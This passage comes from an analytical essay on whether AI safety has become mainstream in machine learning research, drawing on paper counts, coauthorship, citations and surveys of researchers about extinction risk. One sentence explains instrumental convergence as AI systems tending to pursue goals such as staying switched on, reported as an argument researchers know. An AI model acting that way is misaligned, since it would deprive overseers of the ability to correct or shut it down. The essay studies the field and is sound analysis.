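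The list also includes researchers who may not belong to the community that Ahmed and colleagues described. Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, and all three employ many people who mainly work on making models more capable. Among organizations credited with leading the work, MATS, a fellowship program that pairs newer researchers with experienced mentors, ranks first with 48 papers. Mila, a large AI institute in Montreal whose research goes far beyond safety, ranks second with 46, though the team admits that its classifier credited Mila too loosely. So at least 150 papers have a link to a listed organization, but members of the dedicated community could have written fewer than that.

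Philanthropic funding is much more concentrated than authorship. Open Philanthropy, a charity backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, is credited in 120 papers, and the next two charities, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, in 10 and 8. The 120 papers are a fifth of those with a link but only about 5% of all the safety papers, so Open Philanthropy can't have paid for most of the growth directly. It may have had a larger indirect effect, for example by training people who later found other jobs. An acknowledgment may also refer to a student's scholarship, which may have had little to do with the choice of subject.

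The same network of funders supports many safety papers and has helped pay for counting them. Semafor reports that the Georgetown center that houses ETO received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, and the tracker had a small grant from BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. This overlap is worth knowing about, but it isn't a reason to dismiss the results, and ETO used a definition much broader than existential risk.

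Growth in safety papers from outside the safety community is good evidence that the work has spread, but weaker evidence that concern about catastrophic failures has spread, because authors can have other reasons to choose the subject. Companies, for example, need models that follow instructions and refuse embarrassing requests. Strauss and colleagues studied generative AI papers from five companies and six universities, dividing credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. They report that safety and reliability make up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The higher share at companies is roughly what one would expect if much safety work also improves products.

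The tracker's summary doesn't break down the papers linked to safety organizations by topic, so it doesn't show how many of the 101 papers on tail topics have such links. If most of them do, while most interpretability and red-teaming papers do not, the wider field would have adopted the safety community's methods but left research on catastrophes to that community. The team has published its data, so somebody could check this fairly quickly.

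### Who works with whom

Coauthorship shows whether groups of researchers work together. Roytburg and Miller built a network from the 6,442 safety and ethics papers in their dataset. They kept the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers and connected any two who had written one together. They scored each author by how many safety and ethics keywords appeared in that author's papers.

In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were between two people in the same group. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers alone. It may seem odd that the total is higher than both parts, but a collaboration between the groups counts once in the total and once against each group. With 277 collaborations inside safety, 214 inside ethics and 100 between them, the shares are:

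- overall: (277 + 214) ÷ 591 = 83.1%
- safety: 277 ÷ 377 = 73.5%
- ethics: 214 ÷ 314 = 68.2%

If people in two groups of similar size chose collaborators at random, about half of collaborations would be within a group. Roytburg and Miller tested against chance more carefully in two ways. In one test, they kept the network fixed, reassigned the safety and ethics labels at random 1,000 times, and recalculated the share of collaborations within a group each time. In the other, they redrew the connections at random but kept each author's number of collaborators the same. Very few of the randomized networks were as divided as the real one (p well below 0.01).

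However, neither test accounts for how authors got their labels. A joint paper counts toward the score of everyone who wrote it, so coauthors tend to get the same label automatically. For example, two people who wrote both of their papers together always get the same label. Shuffling the labels removes this effect, so coauthors in the random networks agree less often than real coauthors would, even if nobody considered the division when choosing coauthors. The gap between safety and ethics is probably real, but 83.1% likely overstates it.

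Some of their other results are also less striking when compared with chance. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups, but on 52.9% when the labels are random. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% expected by chance. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics can, which suggests that ethics is itself loosely connected.

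The study provides little evidence on whether safety has become mainstream, because it compares safety only with ethics, not with the rest of machine learning. A paper by a safety researcher and a computer vision specialist would be a good example of the work spreading, but the network includes the vision specialist only if they write a second paper on safety or ethics.

The authors whom Roytburg and Miller removed may be more informative. Of the 20,690 people with a paper in their collection, 78% had only one. Many of them presumably work mainly on something else, which would fit the tracker's finding that most of the growth comes from outside. But many machine learning students publish once and leave, so the figure might be similar for another subject, such as optimization.

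### Citations per article

Citations are another sign of attention, and safety articles appear to receive more of them than AI articles overall. ETO reports that the average safety article from 2017 to 2022 had 33 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. In ETO's later update, covering 2018 to 2023, the averages were 28 and 16.

AI researchers do not necessarily give a safety paper twice as much attention as a paper on another subject. The newest figures, for 2019 to 2024, can be used to compare articles from the same country or company. The first column of numbers comes from ETO's safety tables and the second from its tables for AI as a whole.

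| Authors from | Citations per safety article | Citations per AI article | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 26.9 | 13.9 | 1.94 |
| China | 35.5 | 22.3 | 1.59 |
| United States | 48.1 | 33.9 | 1.42 |
| India | 13.0 | 11.4 | 1.14 |
| United Kingdom | 37.8 | 34.2 | 1.11 |
| Amazon | 59.0 | 44.7 | 1.32 |
| Microsoft | 99.7 | 104.7 | 0.95 |
| Meta | 70.5 | 112.2 | 0.63 |

Nine countries appear in both sets of tables, and in none of them do safety articles get twice the citations. Part of the overall advantage comes from where the articles are written. The United States contributes to 21% of safety articles but only 14% of AI articles, and American articles get more citations than average on almost any subject. Pooling the nine countries gives about 38 citations per safety article and 24 per AI article, a ratio of 1.6. If the AI articles had the same mix of countries as the safety articles,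 they would average about 27, and the ratio would fall to 1.4. (Articles with authors in two countries count twice in this rough check.)

The citation advantage of safety articles nearly disappears within individual companies. Eight companies appear in the tables for both safety and AI articles. Safety articles have more citations than AI articles at three of them (Amazon, Alibaba and Tencent) and fewer at the other five. These comparisons are arguably fairer than the worldwide average because they hold the employer's reputation and resources roughly constant. The worldwide average also includes much work far from machine learning conferences. For example, one of the ten companies with the most AI articles is the State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity utility, whose articles average 10 citations.

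A comparison of articles of the same age, however, would probably favor safety more. Safety output grew faster than AI output in all nine countries, so the average safety article is younger and has had less time to collect citations. ETO found an especially big jump in safety research in 2023, and these new articles may also be why the average citation count fell from 33 to 28.

### One famous paper

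An average can also depend on very few papers. Suppose a field has 100 papers with 16 citations each, and then publishes one that gets 1,632:

- before: 1,600 ÷ 100 = 16
- after: (1,600 + 1,632) ÷ 101 = 32

The field's average citation count has doubled, though nobody has paid more attention to the first 100 papers. The median paper still has 16 citations.

Real citations are even more uneven than this. Ma and colleagues found that ICLR papers from 2014 to 2024 had a mean of 230 citations and a median of 35. At the seven conferences they studied, the Gini coefficient for citations was usually between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 means every paper has the same number and a value close to 1 means a few papers have nearly all of them.

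Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data seemed to be missing a 2022 OpenAI paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations. They had counted 17,709 citations for all of OpenAI's generative AI research, an average of 278 per paper. Adding the missing paper would raise the total by 73% and the average to about 480. The tracker found only 48 safety papers at the main conferences in 2022, so if this paper was among them, it alone added about 270 citations to that year's average.

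ETO's collection of about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022 is too large for one paper to affect the average so much. Raising the average from 16 citations to 33 would take about 40 papers with 13,000 citations each. But the citations are still concentrated. In ETO's data, 14% of American safety articles are among the most cited tenth of all safety articles from their year, and they received 68% of all citations to American safety articles.

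Safety articles get more citations than AI articles even without the most cited tenth, at least under ETO's definition. With that tenth excluded, American safety articles average about 18 citations, compared with about 10 for American AI articles.

Under that definition, safety articles include many on fairness and explanation. The prominent clusters ETO picked out covered data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and out-of-distribution detection. A citation to a study of gender bias in face recognition counts as much as a citation to a study of loss of control. Neither ETO nor anyone else appears to have published citation averages for papers on rare catastrophic failures.

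### Who gets the citations

The most cited safety research comes largely from companies. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities they studied. The gap remained after they controlled for subject. A company paper had up to about a 9% chance of being among the most cited 1%, compared with roughly 1–2% for a university paper.

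Citations of companies' safety papers may reflect interest in the companies' models more than concern about safety. A researcher who trains a chatbot will probably cite OpenAI's 2022 paper "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" because it describes a standard training method, whether or not the researcher has any view on catastrophic risk. The citation may take up half a line in a list of related work, but citation databases usually count it the same as one from a paper that builds on the cited result.

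The United States contributed to 58% of the most cited tenth of safety articles in ETO's data for 2017 to 2022, 44% for 2018 to 2023, and 30% for 2019 to 2024. China's share fell from 20% to 18% to 16%. Influential safety research may have spread to more countries, which would fit the growth in total output, including an almost 16-fold increase in safety articles from India between 2019 and 2024. But ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions that the newest figures use more accurate records of where authors work, so some of the fall may come from better data.

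### Citations from outside the field

Growing fields also generate their own citations. If each of the tracker's 2,328 safety papers cited ten others in the group, they would average ten citations each without anyone outside safety having read them. A better test of whether safety is mainstream would therefore count how often papers outside safety cite safety papers, and compare this with what their numbers would predict:

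outside interest = (safety's share of the references in non-safety papers) ÷ (safety's share of the papers available to cite)

If safety makes up 4% of the earlier papers but receives 1% of the references from other fields of machine learning, the ratio is 0.25, which suggests that researchers in those fields mostly ignore it. A rise toward 1 over several years would be strong evidence that interest in safety was spreading. No subject would easily reach 1, because researchers mostly cite work on their own subject, so safety's ratio would need to be compared with those of other specialties of similar size.

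One paper on a widely used training method could raise the result by itself, so it would make sense to also report the share of safety papers with at least, say, five outside citations. A language model could read the sentence containing each citation and separate papers that use a result from papers that only mention it. Running the same test on the tail topics, such as scheming and dangerous capabilities, would show whether anyone outside safety cites that work, though the answer would be rough with so few papers.

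None of the teams that counted safety papers has published this test. Roytburg and Miller used coauthorship instead because they consider citations a noisy signal of intellectual influence. The tracker's team lists citation network analysis as possible future work. The data are mostly available, since Ma and colleagues matched 99.3% of their 60,406 papers to a single open database, Semantic Scholar. They also measured something similar for whole conferences and found that about 92% of ICLR papers had at least one citation from a leading conference.

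## What researchers say when asked about risk

Papers, coauthors and citations are indirect evidence of what researchers worry about, but researchers have also answered surveys about it. The longest series of surveys is by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has questioned authors at the main conferences four times since 2016.

### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML to take its survey in 2016 and 2022. In 2023 it added ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

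| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Median probability of extinction or a similar outcome | Share wanting safety research prioritized more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 47% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 70% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 72% |

The 2016 probability comes from Grace and colleagues' *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They asked respondents to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, which the survey called high-level machine intelligence, and to assign probabilities to five long-run outcomes. The median answers were 20% for "extremely good", 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for "extremely bad", with human extinction given as an example. These add up to 80% rather than 100% because each median was calculated separately.

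The same respondents were skeptical of a well-known argument for expecting disaster, which holds that AI systems able to improve AI would set off an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in capability. Half gave the argument a 40% chance or less of being broadly correct, and only 29% gave it more than 60%. Many evidently thought an extremely bad outcome was possible without accepting that it would happen this way.

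Later rounds added a direct question about the chance that AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in 2023 the median answer from 1,321 people was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. For 2024, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%.

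The doubling of the median exaggerates the change in researchers' answers. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% once half the respondents say 10% or more. In 2024, 51% did, counting all versions of the question together. If two in every hundred respondents had said 5% instead of 10%, the median would have stayed at 5%. The mean, which doesn't jump in this way, rose by about two percentage points.

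*Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, by Hanania, gives quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% for the 2024 answers. The median of 10% is too high to be a tail risk in the usual sense. Only the least worried quarter, at 1% or below, came close to treating catastrophe as a rare event, and even they may have meant something far likelier than system B's one failure in a million. Hanania takes the spread as a sign that the field can't agree on anything, which is fair as a comment on the number, but there is more agreement that the number isn't negligible.

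### Who answers

In 2024, AI Impacts sent 19,874 survey invitations and received 2,052 responses, about one in ten. After removing responses from people it had invited by mistake, it analyzed 1,580. If worried researchers are more likely to reply, the published figures on risk are too high.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, worked through the size of this problem in a 2024 comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online discussion of the previous round. About 40% of respondents had put at least 10% on extinction or something similarly bad. He supposed that concerned researchers were three times as likely to answer as the rest, and concluded that the real share would be about 20%. The calculation is:

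true share = observed share ÷ (observed share + 3 × (1 − observed share))

Suppose authors who put the risk at 10% or more were three times as likely to answer the survey as other authors, which would be a very strong bias. A survey result of 40% would then mean that 18% of all authors hold that view, close to Christiano's round figure. The 51% in 2024 would mean that 26% do.

About 760 people, or 51% of the 1,489 who answered, put the risk at 10% or more. If everyone who ignored the invitation put it below 10%, those 760 would still be 3.8% of everyone invited. That figure is implausible as an estimate, but it is the lowest the data allow, and it needs no assumption about who replied.

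AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, written by Grace, gives several reasons to think the bias is much smaller than that. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Respondents received $50, which gave indifferent people a reason to take part. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit when extinction came up. The team also looked up details of people who had not replied, and the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which covers the 2023 round, reports that most groups responded at similar rates.

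People who did their undergraduate degree in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate. They gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment than other respondents, so including more of them would have raised the overall estimate. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, according to Portfolio, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. This could bias the figures in either direction.

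Grace looked separately at respondents who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, meaning at most that the subject had come up in conversation a few times. Their median was also 5%, which is her best evidence that the 2023 result didn't come from activists who filled in the survey to make a point.

When people who can't remember ever thinking about a subject give the same number as everyone else, they may be politely guessing "unlikely but possible" rather than expressing worry. Grace reports that people who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, which suggests that the guess holds up after reflection. Still, it is hard to call a 5% estimate concern when it comes from someone who can't remember thinking about the subject.

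Strong self-selection has a much larger effect elsewhere. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk that used nearly the same question. The median answer before the talk was about 50%, ten times the figure for conference authors in 2023. Slightly different wording and the two-year gap may explain some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from who chooses to attend such an event.

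### How the question is worded

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to different versions of the extinction question. In 2023, the median answer was 5% for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances in general, 10% for the same outcome caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and 5% for AI advances causing it within the next 100 years.

These answers can't all be right, because extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any cause. Respondents were assigned to groups at random, so the difference must come from the wording, or possibly from chance. The most likely explanation is that naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. The results for the 100-year version are less strange, because they suggest that people who expect a catastrophe expect it within 100 years.

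Other wording effects are larger. In 2024, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098, according to Portfolio. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main limitations of expert surveys.

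The wording effect that matters most for tail risk comes from a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, which Grace discusses in the FAQ. They showed some respondents examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". These respondents' estimates of extinction risk were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered the usual way. A reduction of that size would turn a 5% risk into about 1 in 20 million.

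Grace replies that, as far as she knows, researchers have seen the effect only once, and that a person who meant 0.0001% would more naturally type 0 or 1 than 5. Her second point is convincing about the people who typed 5, but less convincing about whether they had a stable number in mind before someone asked. Expected loss is proportional to the estimated probability, so a method that can move the estimate by a factor of nearly a million gives little idea of the size of a tail risk. It can still show whether opinion is changing if the wording stays the same, and AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical since 2016.

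Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI is an extinction threat, and connects the survey to the effective altruism movement. Grace answers that half of the respondents were asked about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction was mentioned to them. More importantly here, she concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% or 10% is literal extinction, because the question combines extinction with "disempowerment". Some written comments suggest that the fraction is low.

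The definition of catastrophe can change the answer as much as the wording of the question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in a three-round Delphi study, in which participants see one another's reasoning between rounds. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A $100 billion loss would be terrible, but the world would recover from it. The panel also included policy and governance specialists who may never have published at a machine learning conference, so its answers can't be added to the AI Impacts series.

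### Answers that cost nothing

Respondents receive the same $50 whatever they answer, and they can say that safety research deserves more priority without committing to do any or saying what should get less money or fewer people.

In the 2024 survey, 72% of the researchers wanted more safety research, but only about half as many wanted to slow AI down, which would involve a sacrifice. AI Impacts asked which pace of AI development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. By Portfolio's account, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share who wanted a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9%.

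Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, found the 2023 answers contradictory. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. He thought anyone who believed this should also report extreme concern about it, as he did, but many did not. In 2024, 83% of respondents reported substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, 77% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

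Different time frames explain part of the contradiction. The concern questions cover the next thirty years, while the main extinction question has no time limit, so a person could consistently expect a disaster in the 2080s and worry about deepfakes now. People also commonly rank concerns by how soon or how likely they are, though this ignores how bad the outcome would be, as accuracy did in the comparison of systems A and B. Even so, 46% of respondents expressed substantial concern about the kind of failure that only a few dozen papers in the published counts study directly.

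Open questions, which don't suggest an answer, produce much lower figures. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is apparently the 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues that Grace criticizes for its 4% response rate. The result is consistent with the AI Impacts data, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about something else. But the 3% may be the better measure of attention, because people choose research topics from what is already on their minds, and a risk they consider only when a survey prompts them is unlikely to become a project.

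How much weight researchers' answers deserve also depends on how well they know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts. 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the basic arguments for expecting loss of control. It holds that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

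Field takes the link between knowing the arguments and worrying about the risk as a reason to explain the concepts better. That may be right, but people who already worry about a risk also read more about it, so the same pattern would appear even if learning the arguments changed nobody's mind. The percentages are also rough because the sample was 111 people, and 78% could easily be 70% or 85% in a larger one.

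### The surveys beside the paper counts

The table compares the two kinds of evidence and adds a survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which questioned 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2019. The narrow share is the proportion of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS papers classed as safety in the tracker. The broad share is Stanford HAI's count of security and safety papers at six conferences, divided by Silva's totals.

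| Year | Authors wanting safety prioritized more | Median probability of extinction or similar | Narrow share of papers | Broad share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 47% | 5% | – | – |
| 2019 | 68% | – | 0.3% | – |
| 2020 | – | – | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| 2021 | – | – | 0.7% | 3.4% |
| 2022 | 69% | 5% | 1.0% | 4.3% |
| 2023 | 70% | 5% | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| 2024 | 72% | 10% | 4.2% | 4.4% |
| 2025 | – | – | 6.1% | 4.0% |
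| 2026 (partial) | – | – | 8.3% | – |

The 2026 paper share leaves out NeurIPS, which meets in December.

In 2019, about two-thirds of the surveyed authors wanted more priority for safety, while the tracker found 9 safety papers among 2,701. Even if people who cared about safety had been three times as likely to answer the survey, the share wanting more priority would still have been about 41%. Anyone judging machine learning researchers' concern for safety by that year's paper count would have concluded that almost none cared.

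However, the survey and the tracker used different definitions of safety. Zhang and colleagues described it broadly, as work that makes AI more reliable, easier to trust, and more likely to do what its operator wants. An author who wanted image classifiers to handle bad weather could sincerely answer "more". Such work falls under the broad share, which was already about 3% in 2020. AI Impacts describes safety research as work aimed at minimizing the potential risks of AI, which is closer to the tracker's definition but would also cover bias and privacy. Neither survey shows how many of the people who wanted more safety research were thinking of catastrophes.

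"More" is also vague. A respondent who wanted the narrow share to double from 0.3% to 0.6% would have given the same answer as one who wanted it to reach 20%. By 2024 the narrow share was about twelve times its 2019 level, yet the share of authors wanting more had risen by four points. It seems more likely that most of them were not keeping track of how much safety research existed, and would have said "more" at any level, than that they had wanted much more than a twelvefold increase. In 2019 the authors reported, on average, only moderate familiarity with AI safety as a concept.

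Stated priority and paper counts also rose at different times. Priority rose most between 2016 and 2019, from 47% to 68%, although some of the increase may reflect the different wording of the two surveys. AI Impacts' own question gave 69% by 2022, when the narrow share was still 1.0%. Most of the growth in papers came after that, while opinion on priority barely moved. If paper counts were a good gauge of concern, authors in 2024 should have been about twelve times as concerned as authors in 2019, and the surveys show no increase near that size.

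The median probability of extinction rose in 2024, the same year the narrow share nearly tripled, but this is weak evidence that the two are linked. The series has only four points, the jump in the median depends on a small shift across a round number, and AI Impacts asked its questions in December 2024, after the year's conference papers had been accepted. The new chatbots of 2023 could also have affected both.

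The number of papers, whether low or rising, is therefore poor evidence of how worried researchers are. The broad share supports this, since it fluctuated between 3.1% and 4.4% while large majorities of researchers kept asking for more safety work.

Nobody knows yet whether opinion has changed since 2024. AI Impacts has published no later survey, and the only more recent poll of authors is small. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 survey by the technology site Cybernews of 103 people who had published on AI and machine learning. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, compared with 34% who wanted a slower pace in the AI Impacts survey. The margin of error for a sample this small is about 10 percentage points, so the difference could be chance, and the two surveys used different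 questions. The Cybernews survey also found that 30.4% thought it very plausible that a system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, while 7.8% thought it not at all plausible.

### When authors had to write about harm

In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a broader impact statement covering the ethical aspects of the work and its possible good and bad consequences for society. Researchers with highly theoretical papers could write that the requirement did not apply to them. The following year, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist.

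As a survey, the requirement had a great advantage over a questionnaire because researchers could not ignore it. The conference accepted about 1,900 papers that year, while the first AI Impacts survey had 352 respondents. But the statements were public and signed, and their authors knew that reviewers would read them. An anonymous respondent can put the chance of human extinction at 10% without consequences, whereas an author who wrote the same about their own algorithm would risk having the paper rejected.

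The most useful baseline is what researchers write about risk when nobody has asked them. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Fifteen connected the project to a societal need, and only one discussed its potential for harm. The papers mostly justified their work by performance, generalization, efficiency and novelty. Highly cited papers aren't typical, and one in 100 is a rough figure, compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. But the later half of the sample comes from the same two conferences and about the same years as the researchers surveyed by Zhang and colleagues, two-thirds of whom wanted safety to have more priority.

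A paper that doesn't mention harm is very weak evidence that its authors see none. In 2019 an author could tick "more" in a questionnaire and then submit a paper that didn't mention risk, because neither the reviewers nor the page limit gave them a reason to include it.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) sorts 300 of the 2020 statements by how they express consequences, for instance how specifically or how uncertainly, and by the area of life affected. It highlights bias, the environment, labor and privacy, but not loss of control or mass-casualty misuse. Most harms in the highlighted areas are frequent or gradual, like a hiring program that rejects too many women, or the electricity used to train a model.

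The format of the statements explains some of this. Authors wrote about the consequences of one paper, and very few single papers could plausibly cause a catastrophe. Someone who believes that AI as a whole carries a 10% risk of disaster might see no such risk in their new method for compressing images. The extinction question in the AI Impacts survey covers all future AI advances, so respondents can report a large worry much more easily.

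Thematic analysis also hides rare answers, because it groups statements by recurring ideas. If one statement in 200 had discussed losing control of AI, a sample of 300 would contain one or two, too few to form a theme. At that rate, there would still be 9 or 10 such statements across the whole conference, compared with the 26 papers that the tracker classed as safety across all three conferences that year. Searching all the 2020 statements for mentions of extinction, loss of control and weapons would take an afternoon and show how many there were.

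## When counts and concern move separately

The surveys and the paper counts give different dates for when researchers began to take safety seriously, but both can be right. The number of safety papers depends partly on how many authors worry about rare catastrophes and partly on what the other authors choose to write about. The other authors probably far outnumber the worried ones, so a small change in their choice of topics can affect the count more than a large change in concern.

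### A formula for the share

Let s be the share of accepted papers that a classifier labels as safety. Let c be the fraction of authors whom tail risk moves to choose their research, a the chance that such an author's paper gets the safety label, and b the same chance for everyone else. If each author has one paper, then:

s = c·a + (1 − c)·b

Suppose c is 5%, a is 6%, and nobody else writes safety papers:

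- s = 0.05 × 0.06 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.3%

Now suppose the other authors take up the subject at the same 6% rate:

- s = 0.05 × 0.06 + 0.95 × 0.06 = 6.0%

In this example, the share rises 20-fold while concern stays at 5%. The values of c and a are invented, but the resulting shares are close to the tracker's for 2019 (0.3%) and 2025 (6.1%), so we can't rule out from the totals alone that concern stayed flat.

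In the second calculation, s no longer depends on c. If everyone writes safety papers at the same 6% rate, s is 6% whether worried authors make up none of the field, 5% of it or half of it, so even a perfect classifier could not detect concern.

The share is also far more sensitive to b than to a. With c at 5%, raising b by one percentage point raises s by 0.95 points, while raising a by the same amount raises s by 0.05 points.

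Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of concern from the share:

c = (s − b) ÷ (a − b)

Suppose s is 6% and half of the papers by worried authors get the label, so a is 50%. The estimate of c then depends heavily on b:

| Other authors' rate (b) | Implied fraction of worried authors (c) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10.2% |
| 3% | 6.4% |
| 5% | 2.2% |

Nobody has measured b, and an error of four points changes the estimate of concern almost fivefold.

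Most papers have several authors, so the fraction of authors who worry about tail risk can be very different from the fraction of papers with a worried author. If 5% of authors worry about it and each paper has five authors chosen at random, about 23% of papers have at least one worried author. The formula still works if c is the fraction of papers instead of people.

### When a rise is evidence of concern

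A rise in s is evidence of growing concern only so far as the rise would have been less likely if concern had not grown. Bayes' rule expresses this as:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the rise if concern grew ÷ chance of the rise if it did not)

Suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that concern grew or didn't. If the rise in workshops and papers was 90% likely with growing concern and 10% likely without it, the likelihood ratio is 9, and this person should become 90% confident that concern grew. But if a new industry made the rise 80% likely even without growing concern, the ratio is only 1.125, and their confidence should go from 50% to 53%.

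With those last numbers, a flat share would have been stronger evidence than the rise. A flat share had a 10% chance if concern grew and a 20% chance if it did not, so seeing one would have lowered confidence that concern grew from 50% to 33%. Anything that could have raised b alone therefore makes the growth in safety papers less informative about concern.

### Chatbots that have to refuse

A company with a public chatbot has a commercial reason to stop it from insulting customers or explaining how to build a bomb. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes three incentives for companies to do safety research: reputation, regulation and more useful products. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but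 it also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to embarrass their makers.

Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Better ways of using human feedback were the largest category, with 31 papers.

The conference papers followed a similar pattern. Silva notes that work on red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards grew as companies released chat models. Based on the published shares, papers on attacking, testing or constraining models rose from about 6 in 2020 to about 770 in 2025, accounting for roughly 61% of the increase in safety papers. Papers on agent foundations, a mathematical subject with no obvious product, rose from 6 to about 8, while the ten conferences nearly tripled in size.

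Agent foundations did not grow, which is arguably a sign that growing concern did not cause most of the increase. But worried researchers may have moved from theory to experiments once there were capable models to experiment on. The figures don't track whether the people who once wrote theory papers now write about language models.

Interpretability accounts for most of the rest of the increase. Chatbot companies have less immediate use for it, but Delaney and colleagues point out that it suits academics because it doesn't require the largest models and lends itself to publication. A student could choose it for those reasons without thinking about catastrophes.

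Strauss and colleagues found that corporate research increasingly concentrates on alignment and pre-release testing, and that only universities still work on ethics and bias. Commercial incentives might produce that split, but a general rise in concern about harm would not obviously do so. Still, an engineer who makes a chatbot refuse to explain how to build a bomb may be acting both for the company and out of fear that someone will build one.

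### New labels, grants and categories

Some researchers may also have entered the safety count just by moving from image classifiers to language models. If this kind of relabelling explained the whole rise, the reliability class's share should have fallen by about 6 percentage points between 2020 and 2025. Silva plans to release the data, which would make this easy to check. Relabelled ethics papers can't be the main source of the rise, because their share held fairly steady.

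*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes another kind of relabelling, called safety by association. Work from a safety team or a famous safety researcher is labelled safety by default, even if the same work by other people would count as ordinary capabilities research. Ren and colleagues also argue that researchers present general work as safety to appeal to grantmakers. Both claims are plausible, but the paper does not measure how often either happens.

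Grants directly funded only a small part of the growth, judging by the acknowledgments in the tracker's papers. They may have had more influence on applicants who were not funded, but acknowledgments don't list those applicants.

New submission categories probably had less effect, since shares in the tracker were similar at ICLR, which lists safety as a subject area, and NeurIPS, which does not. AAAI's special tracks can't have affected the tracker, which doesn't cover AAAI.

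### Safety scores that follow ability

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety. To find out which benchmarks allow it, they tested 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They combined the results into one ability score per model, giving more weight to tests that separate the models well. They then ranked the same models by ability and by safety and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

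A correlation of 100% means the more able model always scores as safer, and a negative figure means more able models tend to score as less safe. Ren and colleagues call anything below 40% low. For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes moral considerations in everyday situations | 82.2% |
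| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
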